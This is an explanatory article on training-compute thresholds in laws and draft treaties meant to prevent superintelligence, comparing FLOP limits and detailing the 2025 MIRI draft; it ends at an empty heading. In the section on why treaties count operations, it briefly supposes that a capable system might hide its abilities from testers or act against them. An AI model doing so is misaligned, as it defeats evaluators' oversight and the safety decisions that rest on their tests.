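# Training-compute thresholds in proposed treaties to prevent superintelligence

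## What is a training-compute threshold, and why would a treaty use one?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a law or treaty regulates the training of an AI model. Depending on the rules, a developer who plans to exceed the threshold must report the training run, submit to monitoring, or abandon the run. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used thresholds to identify the most advanced models for closer scrutiny. Several draft international agreements would use them to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations.

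### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each operation is a step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. A rule can limit the FLOP used in a training run, regardless of how many chips the developer uses or how long they run, or it can limit the FLOP/s of hardware.

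Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model, which consists of billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large and varied dataset. Post-training is any training after that, such as training on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation used for inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular model answers so many requests that its inference total can exceed its training total by several orders of magnitude.

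There is less agreement on whether to count post-training. Heim and Koessler would measure only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much compute when they wrote. That reason is now weaker. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-written by Heim, puts post-training at roughly 20 percent of the compute budget of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit for post-training.

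### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most language models one short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from two passes the computer makes for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. In the backward pass, the software works out how far to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

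Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.

An inspector who knows nothing about the model can reach a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s. Developers typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent, Meta's cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP every second and take some 67 days to reach Llama's total. It would pass the MIRI draft's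 limit in less than two days.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. A difference that size matters little to a regulator whose categories are a factor of ten apart. Under a prohibition, however, it matters for any run close to the threshold, so a treaty would have to specify which method decides.

### Why a treaty would count operations

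Scaling laws are the reason to expect that the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is related to its ability. Researchers found that as pretraining compute grows, along with parameters and data, a model's error in predicting unseen text (its pretraining loss) falls smoothly and fairly predictably. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks, although performance at any one task can improve late and abruptly.

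Arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how abruptly an ability can appear. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. The dispute changes little for a regulator, who usually needs to know whether a model can do the task.

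This unpredictability leads to the main argument for a compute limit. Finding out what a model can do requires testing it once it is trained. For most products this is acceptable, because a regulator can test before release and withhold permission. Treaty drafters fear that for superintelligence, the end of training may already be too late. By then a thief could copy the model's parameters, or the developer could have started using it internally, and a sufficiently capable system might hide its abilities from the testers or act against them. A run's compute, however, can be calculated from the developer's plans before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross a given threshold, because committing tens of thousands of chips requires a budget. An inspectorate could therefore refuse permission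 before the run begins.

The argument depends on the premise that a model is dangerous as soon as it is trained, even before it is released. Someone who thinks harm comes mainly from public release has much less reason to prefer a compute threshold to a test of the model.

Erben and colleagues list four advantages of compute as a regulatory measure for the EU: it roughly tracks capability, developers and regulators can determine it early, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost. Outside checking is especially useful between states that distrust each other, because a cloud company or an inspector can observe how many chips ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or training data. The 6ND formula requires those details, which developers guard, so an international check would probably rely on the hardware method.

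Cost matters to domestic regulators because a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler calculated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented computing and 10^25 about $7 million. At the same rate, 10^24 would cost around $700,000. Many firms and some academic laboratories can raise that much, and the price keeps falling. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. This fourth advantage is therefore much weaker at the level of the MIRI draft. The rule would bind far more organisations than the handful that train the largest models, and inspectors would have more to watch.

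Heim and Koessler add that it is hard for developers to manipulate training compute to make a model seem less capable than it is. A developer can train a model to underperform on a benchmark while keeping its underlying ability, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute every year, so a fixed limit becomes less effective over time.

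### Thresholds in existing law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

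| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence of exceeding it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer notifies the European Commission, evaluates the model, mitigates systemic risks, reports serious incidents and maintains cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer notifies the government and reports its security measures and safety test results | Revoked |
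| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer publishes information about the model and reports critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Nobody may carry out the training run | Proposal |

Congress has yet to pass a comparable federal law, and not all the bills before it in 2026 are based on compute. In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The core of the draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. Under that bill, duties such as audits and incident reports scale with the developer's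 size, according to the sponsors' summary as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A draft AI safety bill that was circulating in Congress in October sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The investor David Sacks, who attributed the text to the AI company Anthropic, complained that the bill's frontier category would eventually include most of Silicon Valley.

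In all the laws in the table, crossing the threshold triggers duties. A company may train a model of any size in Brussels or San Francisco if it files the required reports and does the required tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on frontier regulation around another duty, implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further. According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, though an official would exercise that power over a particular model. A treaty such as MIRI's would prohibit every training run above the threshold, even if the developer could show that the model would be harmless.

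The EU Act also lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, so a dangerous model that used little compute does not automatically escape. Erben and colleagues write that the threshold does not need to be perfect because this second route exists. A treaty that relies on the threshold alone would have no other way to cover such a model.

### From filter to prohibition

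Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each link is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk". The threshold separates the few models that deserve scrutiny from the many that almost certainly do not, and evaluations of those few then determine what the developer has to do. Regulators may attach some precautions to the compute figure itself, provided that they can drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

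In their account, two rules of thumb follow from this: a cruder measure should carry cheaper and less definitive requirements, and a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold. The MIRI draft breaks both rules. It attaches the most definitive requirement possible to a crude measure, and its threshold is a tenth of Europe's and a hundredth of California's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes registration requirements, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, from substantive restrictions, which call for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. It concedes that cost and compute may be the only tenable proxies until governments have agencies able to evaluate AI systems well.

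A prohibition also removes the filter's second stage, the evaluation of models above the threshold. Those models are never trained, so testing them can't reveal that the threshold is too low. The drafters can answer that forbidding too much is safer than forbidding too little, because the first error would lose some useful models and the second could be irreversible. I find no reply to this in Heim and Koessler, who offer rules of thumb for general regulation and assume that a regulator can correct an error later.

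That answer covers harmless models above the line but not dangerous models below it, which are the subject of the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) mainly argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Hooker wrote it as head of the research lab at Cohere, a company that develops language models. None of the policies she examined justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure.

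Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which is more than twenty times its size. But the 6ND formula counts training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so their training compute was roughly 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fivefold difference. The example is still evidence against a fixed limit, since the better model falls below 10^24 FLOP and the worse one above it, but it is weaker evidence than the parameter counts suggest.

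Hooker's second objection is that a model can be improved with little or no additional training compute, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers or giving it search tools. She cites estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below a threshold might match those above it if it uses enough computation when it runs. This objection applies fully to a prohibition, because a treaty that misses such a model has permitted what it was meant to prevent, while a reporting law that misses it loses some information.

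Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She notes that scaling laws hold for pretraining loss and often rest on fewer than 100 models, while policymakers need forecasts of specific abilities at scales several orders of magnitude larger. A ban at 10^24 operations partly avoids this difficulty, because developers have already trained many models above that level and know what the methods of the time produced. But it still requires predicting what future methods will achieve with the same number of operations.

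Other objections are much weaker when the purpose is prohibition. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) stresses that risk depends on the setting in which people use a model and on its safety training, neither of which a FLOP count measures. This objection is sound for a rule meant to catch biased or unreliable products. But a treaty against superintelligence targets capability itself, so the last link in Heim and Koessler's chain matters less, and the treaty's drafters do not trust present safety training to work at that level of capability.

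Proposals to change the threshold so that regulators aren't overloaded also make sense for allocating auditors' time, but they don't suit a ban. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues therefore advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, so that officials can concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that selects the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index of several measures. In a treaty, a threshold that rises with the industry would permit the growth the treaty is meant to stop, and a ban on the top tenth of models would always forbid some models, however capable or weak they were. To hold capability constant, a treaty would have to lower its threshold as methods improve.

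The critics' objections about how to count compute are stronger under a prohibition. Hooker points out that existing rules don't settle how to count models built from several others, or models that one developer releases and another continues training. Erben and colleagues propose rules that limit paperwork. Their scheme excludes the compute spent on generating reusable synthetic data, and lets developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. If a developer combines ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, the total under the scheme is 10^25, not 10^26. They acknowledge that this could hide compute, but accept the risk because they see no sign that developers exploit it. A developer who did so would avoid a few duties under the EU Act, but under a treaty would gain a model that nobody else is allowed to build.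 Treaty drafters would have to write their counting rules with that incentive in mind, for governments as well as developers.

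## Which proposed treaties set a compute limit, and how far apart are their numbers?

The compute limits in the published drafts range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a million, but they include both regulatory thresholds and bans. Developers must satisfy a regulator to train a model above the lowest limit, and nobody may train one above the highest. The bans alone range from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand, mostly because the drafts differ on whether to stop AI below its current level or let it grow for a while.

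### The drafts of 2023

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *Time* magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system. Governments would lower the ceiling as training algorithms became more efficient. Yudkowsky gave no number for the ceiling. He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, and a fixed limit would probably not stay useful for that long.

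Eliezer Yudkowsky ruled out exempting governments and militaries from a compute limit. The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is more flexible. Article IV of the draft exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP from oversight and lets two thirds of an executive council approve exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

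In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues made a milder proposal, under which an international organisation would certify how well each country regulates civilian AI, and countries that fell short would face trade restrictions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, lists this proposal's threshold as 10^24 FLOP. Above that level a developer would need a licence, but a licensed developer could train a model of any size. Trager and colleagues offered the number as an example and expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

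That autumn, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of recommendations for the British government's AI Safety Summit, proposed a global ban on training above the same number, 10^24 FLOP, which it described as "around the size of ChatGPT". The only exception would be a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory under international control. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

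Miotti gives several reasons for the cap. GPT-4 already scored as well as strong human candidates in professional exams, some experts expected AGI within a few years, and new algorithms kept making systems more powerful with the same compute. Miotti also cites a 1998 projection by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. These are reasons to stop soon, but they don't favour 10^24 over 10^25. Moravec's projection concerns how fast a brain computes, not the total computation needed to train a model. The support for the particular number is weaker. It was about the amount of compute used to train a well-known system, and the vast majority of AI development needs far less.

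A companion paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), turned the cap into treaty language. It set a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, and a 2025 revision left both unchanged. Between the two thresholds, a developer may train a model after showing that it follows suitable safeguards, such as security requirements and outside audits. Scholefield and colleagues list the treaty under 10^21 when they compare proposals, which makes it look a thousand times stricter than it is.

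Even so, 10^21 is very low. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that many operations cost about $700 in rented computing, and one A100 chip at its rated speed would perform them in a little over five weeks. The threshold's effect would depend heavily on how strictly regulators judged the safeguards. In *Taking control*, Miotti would require developers in the middle band to present affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, but concedes that AI experts do not know how to produce it. A regulator who took that standard literally would in effect ban training runs from 10^21 operations upwards.

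Besides restricting training, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would forbid states and companies to deploy, transfer, possess or use any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited its use. A separate clause prohibits AGI and superintelligence whatever their training compute. On paper, this covers a dangerous model trained below the threshold, but inspectors would still need a way to recognise it.

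The parties would meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, which the text describes as an imperfect proxy. An international agency could lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that AGI and superintelligence were safe to build. The treaty counts only 32-bit floating-point operations, a definition that would need fixing before anyone signed. Developers now do most training arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter formats, so most of a modern training run would not count on a literal reading.

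Under Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The upper limit is close to the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the laboratory could have rebuilt the best model of the time but gone hardly any further. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, also calls for a joint laboratory and thresholds that fall over time, but leaves the numbers to negotiators.

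### Higher limits in 2024 and 2025

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes allowing the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or has capabilities that its developer should expect to exceed GPT-4's. Nobody can currently guarantee the safety of such a system, so the proposal would in practice prohibit training one.

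The parameter criterion matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models, because the compute formula C ≈ 6ND counts only the parameters they use for each token. A model that uses all of its 10^12 parameters for every token reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens, a small dataset by recent standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well over the compute limit with fewer than half as many parameters.

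Only PauseAI's capability criterion could catch an efficient model below 10^25 FLOP. But it requires forecasting a model's capabilities, and Scholefield and colleagues report PauseAI's caveat that these are hard to predict and the rule may be hard to enforce. PauseAI also proposes that an international agency approve new training runs for models above a certain size, and suggests a billion parameters. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the approval threshold would be close to the one in the MIRI draft.

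*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and Bilge published with Dave Kasten and James Newport in 2024, sets much higher limits. It requires a licence above 10^25 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^27, according to the comparison of several agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It also requires a licence for changes that increase an existing model's capabilities, however little compute they take. Miotti and Bilge had thus raised their limits in about a year. The new prohibition was a thousand times higher than the one Miotti had drafted with Wasil, and forty times higher than Bilge's absolute limit. A probable reason is that companies had continued training models. By 2024, a ban at 10^24 would have applied to ordinary commercial products, whereas training runs were still some way below 10^27.

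Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, arrived at the same two totals in an essay first published in 2023 as *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* and reissued in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*. He has two limits because he separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they must manage, which include the powerful general systems that already exist (Aguirre 2025, Chapter 8). For a prohibition he wants definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical enforcement. Compute suits that purpose partly because, like enriched uranium, it is scarce and hard to produce. That is a reason to limit compute, but it does not show that the danger begins at 10^27.

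In June 2025, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues returned to a lower limit with their plan for a "pause button". According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the plan would prohibit training runs above 10^25 FLOP and combine inspections, export controls, caps on chip production and chips that work only under licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028. Several models had already passed 10^25 FLOP when they wrote, so the plan includes a safety margin, which makes sense if better methods will soon produce dangerous models with less compute.

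The November 2025 MIRI draft returned to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

| Draft | Date | Licence, approval or monitoring above (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Limits on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | None | A falling ceiling, no number | None given |
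| Trager and colleagues | August 2023 | 10^24 | None | None given |
| Miotti and Wasil | November 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | None |
| Bilge | 2023 | None given | 10^23 outside the joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for everyone | None given |
| PauseAI | October 2024 version | About 1 billion parameters | 10^25, 10^12 parameters or capabilities beyond GPT-4, unless safety is guaranteed | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence above 10^17; prohibition above 10^19 |
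| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence above 10^18; prohibition above 10^20 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | June 2025 | None | 10^25 | None |
| MIRI draft | November 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring above the speed of 16 H100 chips |

### What a limit on speed adds

To enforce a limit on total FLOP, an inspector has to know when a run began, which computations contributed to the same model and whether the developer has reported them all. A limit on speed requires little of this information, because the inspector can multiply the number of connected chips by their rated speed on any day, even when the chips are idle.

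The speed limit also sets a minimum time for exceeding the limit on total compute. Under *A Narrow Path*, a cluster running at the highest permitted speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^27 operations. The plan's licensing thresholds have the same ratio, so a developer running at 10^17 FLOP/s would also take about three years to reach 10^25 operations. Aguirre's speeds are ten times as high and his totals are the same, which cuts both periods to about 116 days. These figures assume that chips run at their full rated speed. At a more typical 40 percent, the periods would be about eight years under *A Narrow Path* and nine and a half months under Aguirre's limits.

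Few developers would spend years on a single training run, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would usually stop a project long before the limit on total compute did. At 40 percent of its rated speed, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips would need nearly five years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but its rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s exceeds the plan's prohibition as soon as Meta connects the chips. Aguirre's two limits would take effect at roughly the same point, because his prohibition on speed begins at about 100,000 H100s and a cluster of that size could reach his total within a plausible training schedule.

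A limit on computing speed can also cover inference, which a cap on total training compute does not. A trained model does more work per day if its operator runs it faster or runs more copies. Aguirre describes hardware features that could enforce speed limits without an inspector on site. Each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. A chip could also stop after a set amount of training or inference until a regulator renewed its licence. Such features could also cap a model's inference speed.

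If a treaty limited only computing speed, a developer could still train on a smaller cluster for as long as necessary. Developers could also divide a run among several sites that each stay within the limit, so the treaty would have to define what counts as one cluster. A limit on total training compute applies in both cases, which is a good reason to include both kinds of limit.

### Why the numbers differ

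The proposed treaties would set different rules for training a model like Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Trager and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a company train it without a licence. Miotti and Wasil would require evidence of safeguards, and the MIRI draft would require approval. Bilge's treaty would let only the international laboratory build it. No draft treats this model as a likely superintelligence. The rules differ because the proposals leave different margins between what they permit and what might be dangerous.

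Miotti and Wasil set their prohibition at about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. A limit that far below the frontier reflects the view that the danger point is unknown and may be close, so developers should scale back. PauseAI and Bilge set their highest limits near GPT-4's compute, which would have held capability at about its 2023 level. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre allowed further growth, setting their prohibition at about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and relying on licensing to control training below it. Their approach preserves more of AI's benefits and would disturb fewer companies, but it depends on a guess about where the danger begins.

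If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported for pre-training, the 26-fold margin between Llama 3.1 and a 10^27 limit would have lasted a little over two years, until the second half of 2026. Leading developers seldom publish their totals, so this is only an extrapolation. If it is roughly right, a ban at 10^27 that seemed permissive in 2024 would now stop the next generation of models, and every prohibition in the table is at or below the compute used in the largest current runs.

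Two drafts with the same number can also differ in effect if they were written at different times. In 2023, when Miotti and Wasil chose 10^24 FLOP, that much compute produced a less capable model than it did in 2025, when MIRI chose the same number. Most authors foresaw this and provided for revision, but at different intervals. Miotti and Wasil wanted a review at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler thought regulators might need to revise a threshold every couple of months, which would be hard for a treaty conference to do.

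### A pause that depends on judged risk

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published up to early 2025 and added their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, projects above a compute threshold would need rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they judged the risks unacceptable.

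A government that rejects a blanket ban might still sign such a treaty, since it would have to stop only if the evidence became alarming. The drafters also don't have to guess how many FLOP would be dangerous. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, whose proposal appears in the same review, go further by using no number. They would reserve development above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory, and prohibit it above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety mechanisms exist.

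Both plans depend on the ability to measure risk, which the review acknowledges was poor. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help.

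The outcome would then depend on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti expects regulators to have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti wants developers to show that it is safe. With evidence this weak, neither side could usually meet its burden, so most disputed projects would continue under the first rule and stop under the second. If a conditional treaty didn't specify who bears the burden, the institutes would make the central decision. An audit could still come too late for a model that becomes dangerous during training.

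### Political status

No government had adopted a treaty limit on training compute by December 2026. In 2023, Miotti had proposed a much faster schedule, in which a leading country would impose a national cap, governments would receive a draft treaty six months after the British summit, and most major AI powers would sign within a year of it. Miotti also cited polls in which 82 percent of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 74 percent of British respondents wanted their government to prevent superhuman AI. None of the reported questions was about a compute limit.

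The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, sets no common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

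## What would the 2025 MIRI draft allow, monitor and prohibit?

The MIRI draft would let anyone train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling an authority. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal, apart from a few authorised exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out these rules in three of the draft's fifteen articles. Article II defines the terms, Article IV regulates training and Article V regulates chips.

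Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would initially consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as reviewing training plans, and could change the thresholds. Either council member could veto any of the technical body's decisions.

### The rules for training

| Compute used in the run | Pre-training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
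|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The developer's government reports any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, to the technical body before the run starts. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. Inspectors representing the United States and China then go to the training site, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and give or withhold written approval. Either side can demand changes. During the run, the technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model,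 and it can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

These rules would apply in every member country, so a laboratory in France or India would need the consent of the United States and China for a training run that cost as little as $10,000, at the prices MIRI assumes. Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't limit their grounds for refusal.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion draft to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a lighter procedure that only required governments to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the international agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, although the agency could extend the period. The agency would also have kept the details confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the MIRI draft the technical body shares them with the United States and China.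 The MIRI version gives the two powers more assurance about each other but reduces other countries' independence and commercial secrecy.

The 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, the Strict Post-training Threshold, targets models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, so a treaty can't realistically stop people from using those models, but it can try to stop anyone from improving them with a large amount of further computation. Article II therefore treats any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, even if the developer is resuming pre-training.

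DeepSeek-R1 shows how tight this limit is. Its total training compute was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training took a fifth of that, as Erben and colleagues estimate, it used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit.

People could keep using every model that existed when the agreement took effect, whatever its training compute. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models that exist when they sign. If one of those could do much of the work of AI research, the agreement would also have to control inference, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Developers would also have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the agreement took effect, and no article imposes a freeze in the meantime.

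The draft needs exceptions because its thresholds apply to AI of every kind, including models that steer cars. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers. The technical body may grant the same exceptions as under the companion draft, for uses such as self-driving vehicles, but either council member can veto them. Article IV's only test for an exception is whether the technical body's Director-General considers the activity safe. An exception can permit a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or make approval the default for a smaller one.

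### What counts towards the total

Article II defines a training run as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters through learning or search. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large-scale searches for the best training settings. Such a search can train many models and discard most of them. The discarded models count too, unlike in Erben and colleagues' scheme.

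Article II of the draft counts either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in operations on 16-bit numbers (FP16), whichever is higher. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths, and they work faster with shorter, less precise ones. If the treaty counted only FP16 equivalents, a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers might have to count only half of the operations. Under the draft's rule, if the conversion is proportional to length, 10^22 operations on 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10^22, and 10^22 operations on 8-bit numbers still count as 10^22. The rule also avoids the 32-bit loophole in Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

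MIRI acknowledges that FLOP counting still needs more precise rules. Article IV limits each training run, but no article explains how to add up successive runs on the same model. Read literally, the draft would let a company put an open model through twenty separate runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP without asking permission, even though the total of 1.8 × 10^23 exceeds the post-training limit.

Generated training data raises a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task during the training run, so the computation for those attempts presumably counts. If another model generates similar material beforehand, that computation apparently doesn't count, because it adjusts no parameters.

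### How the number replaces the definition of superintelligence

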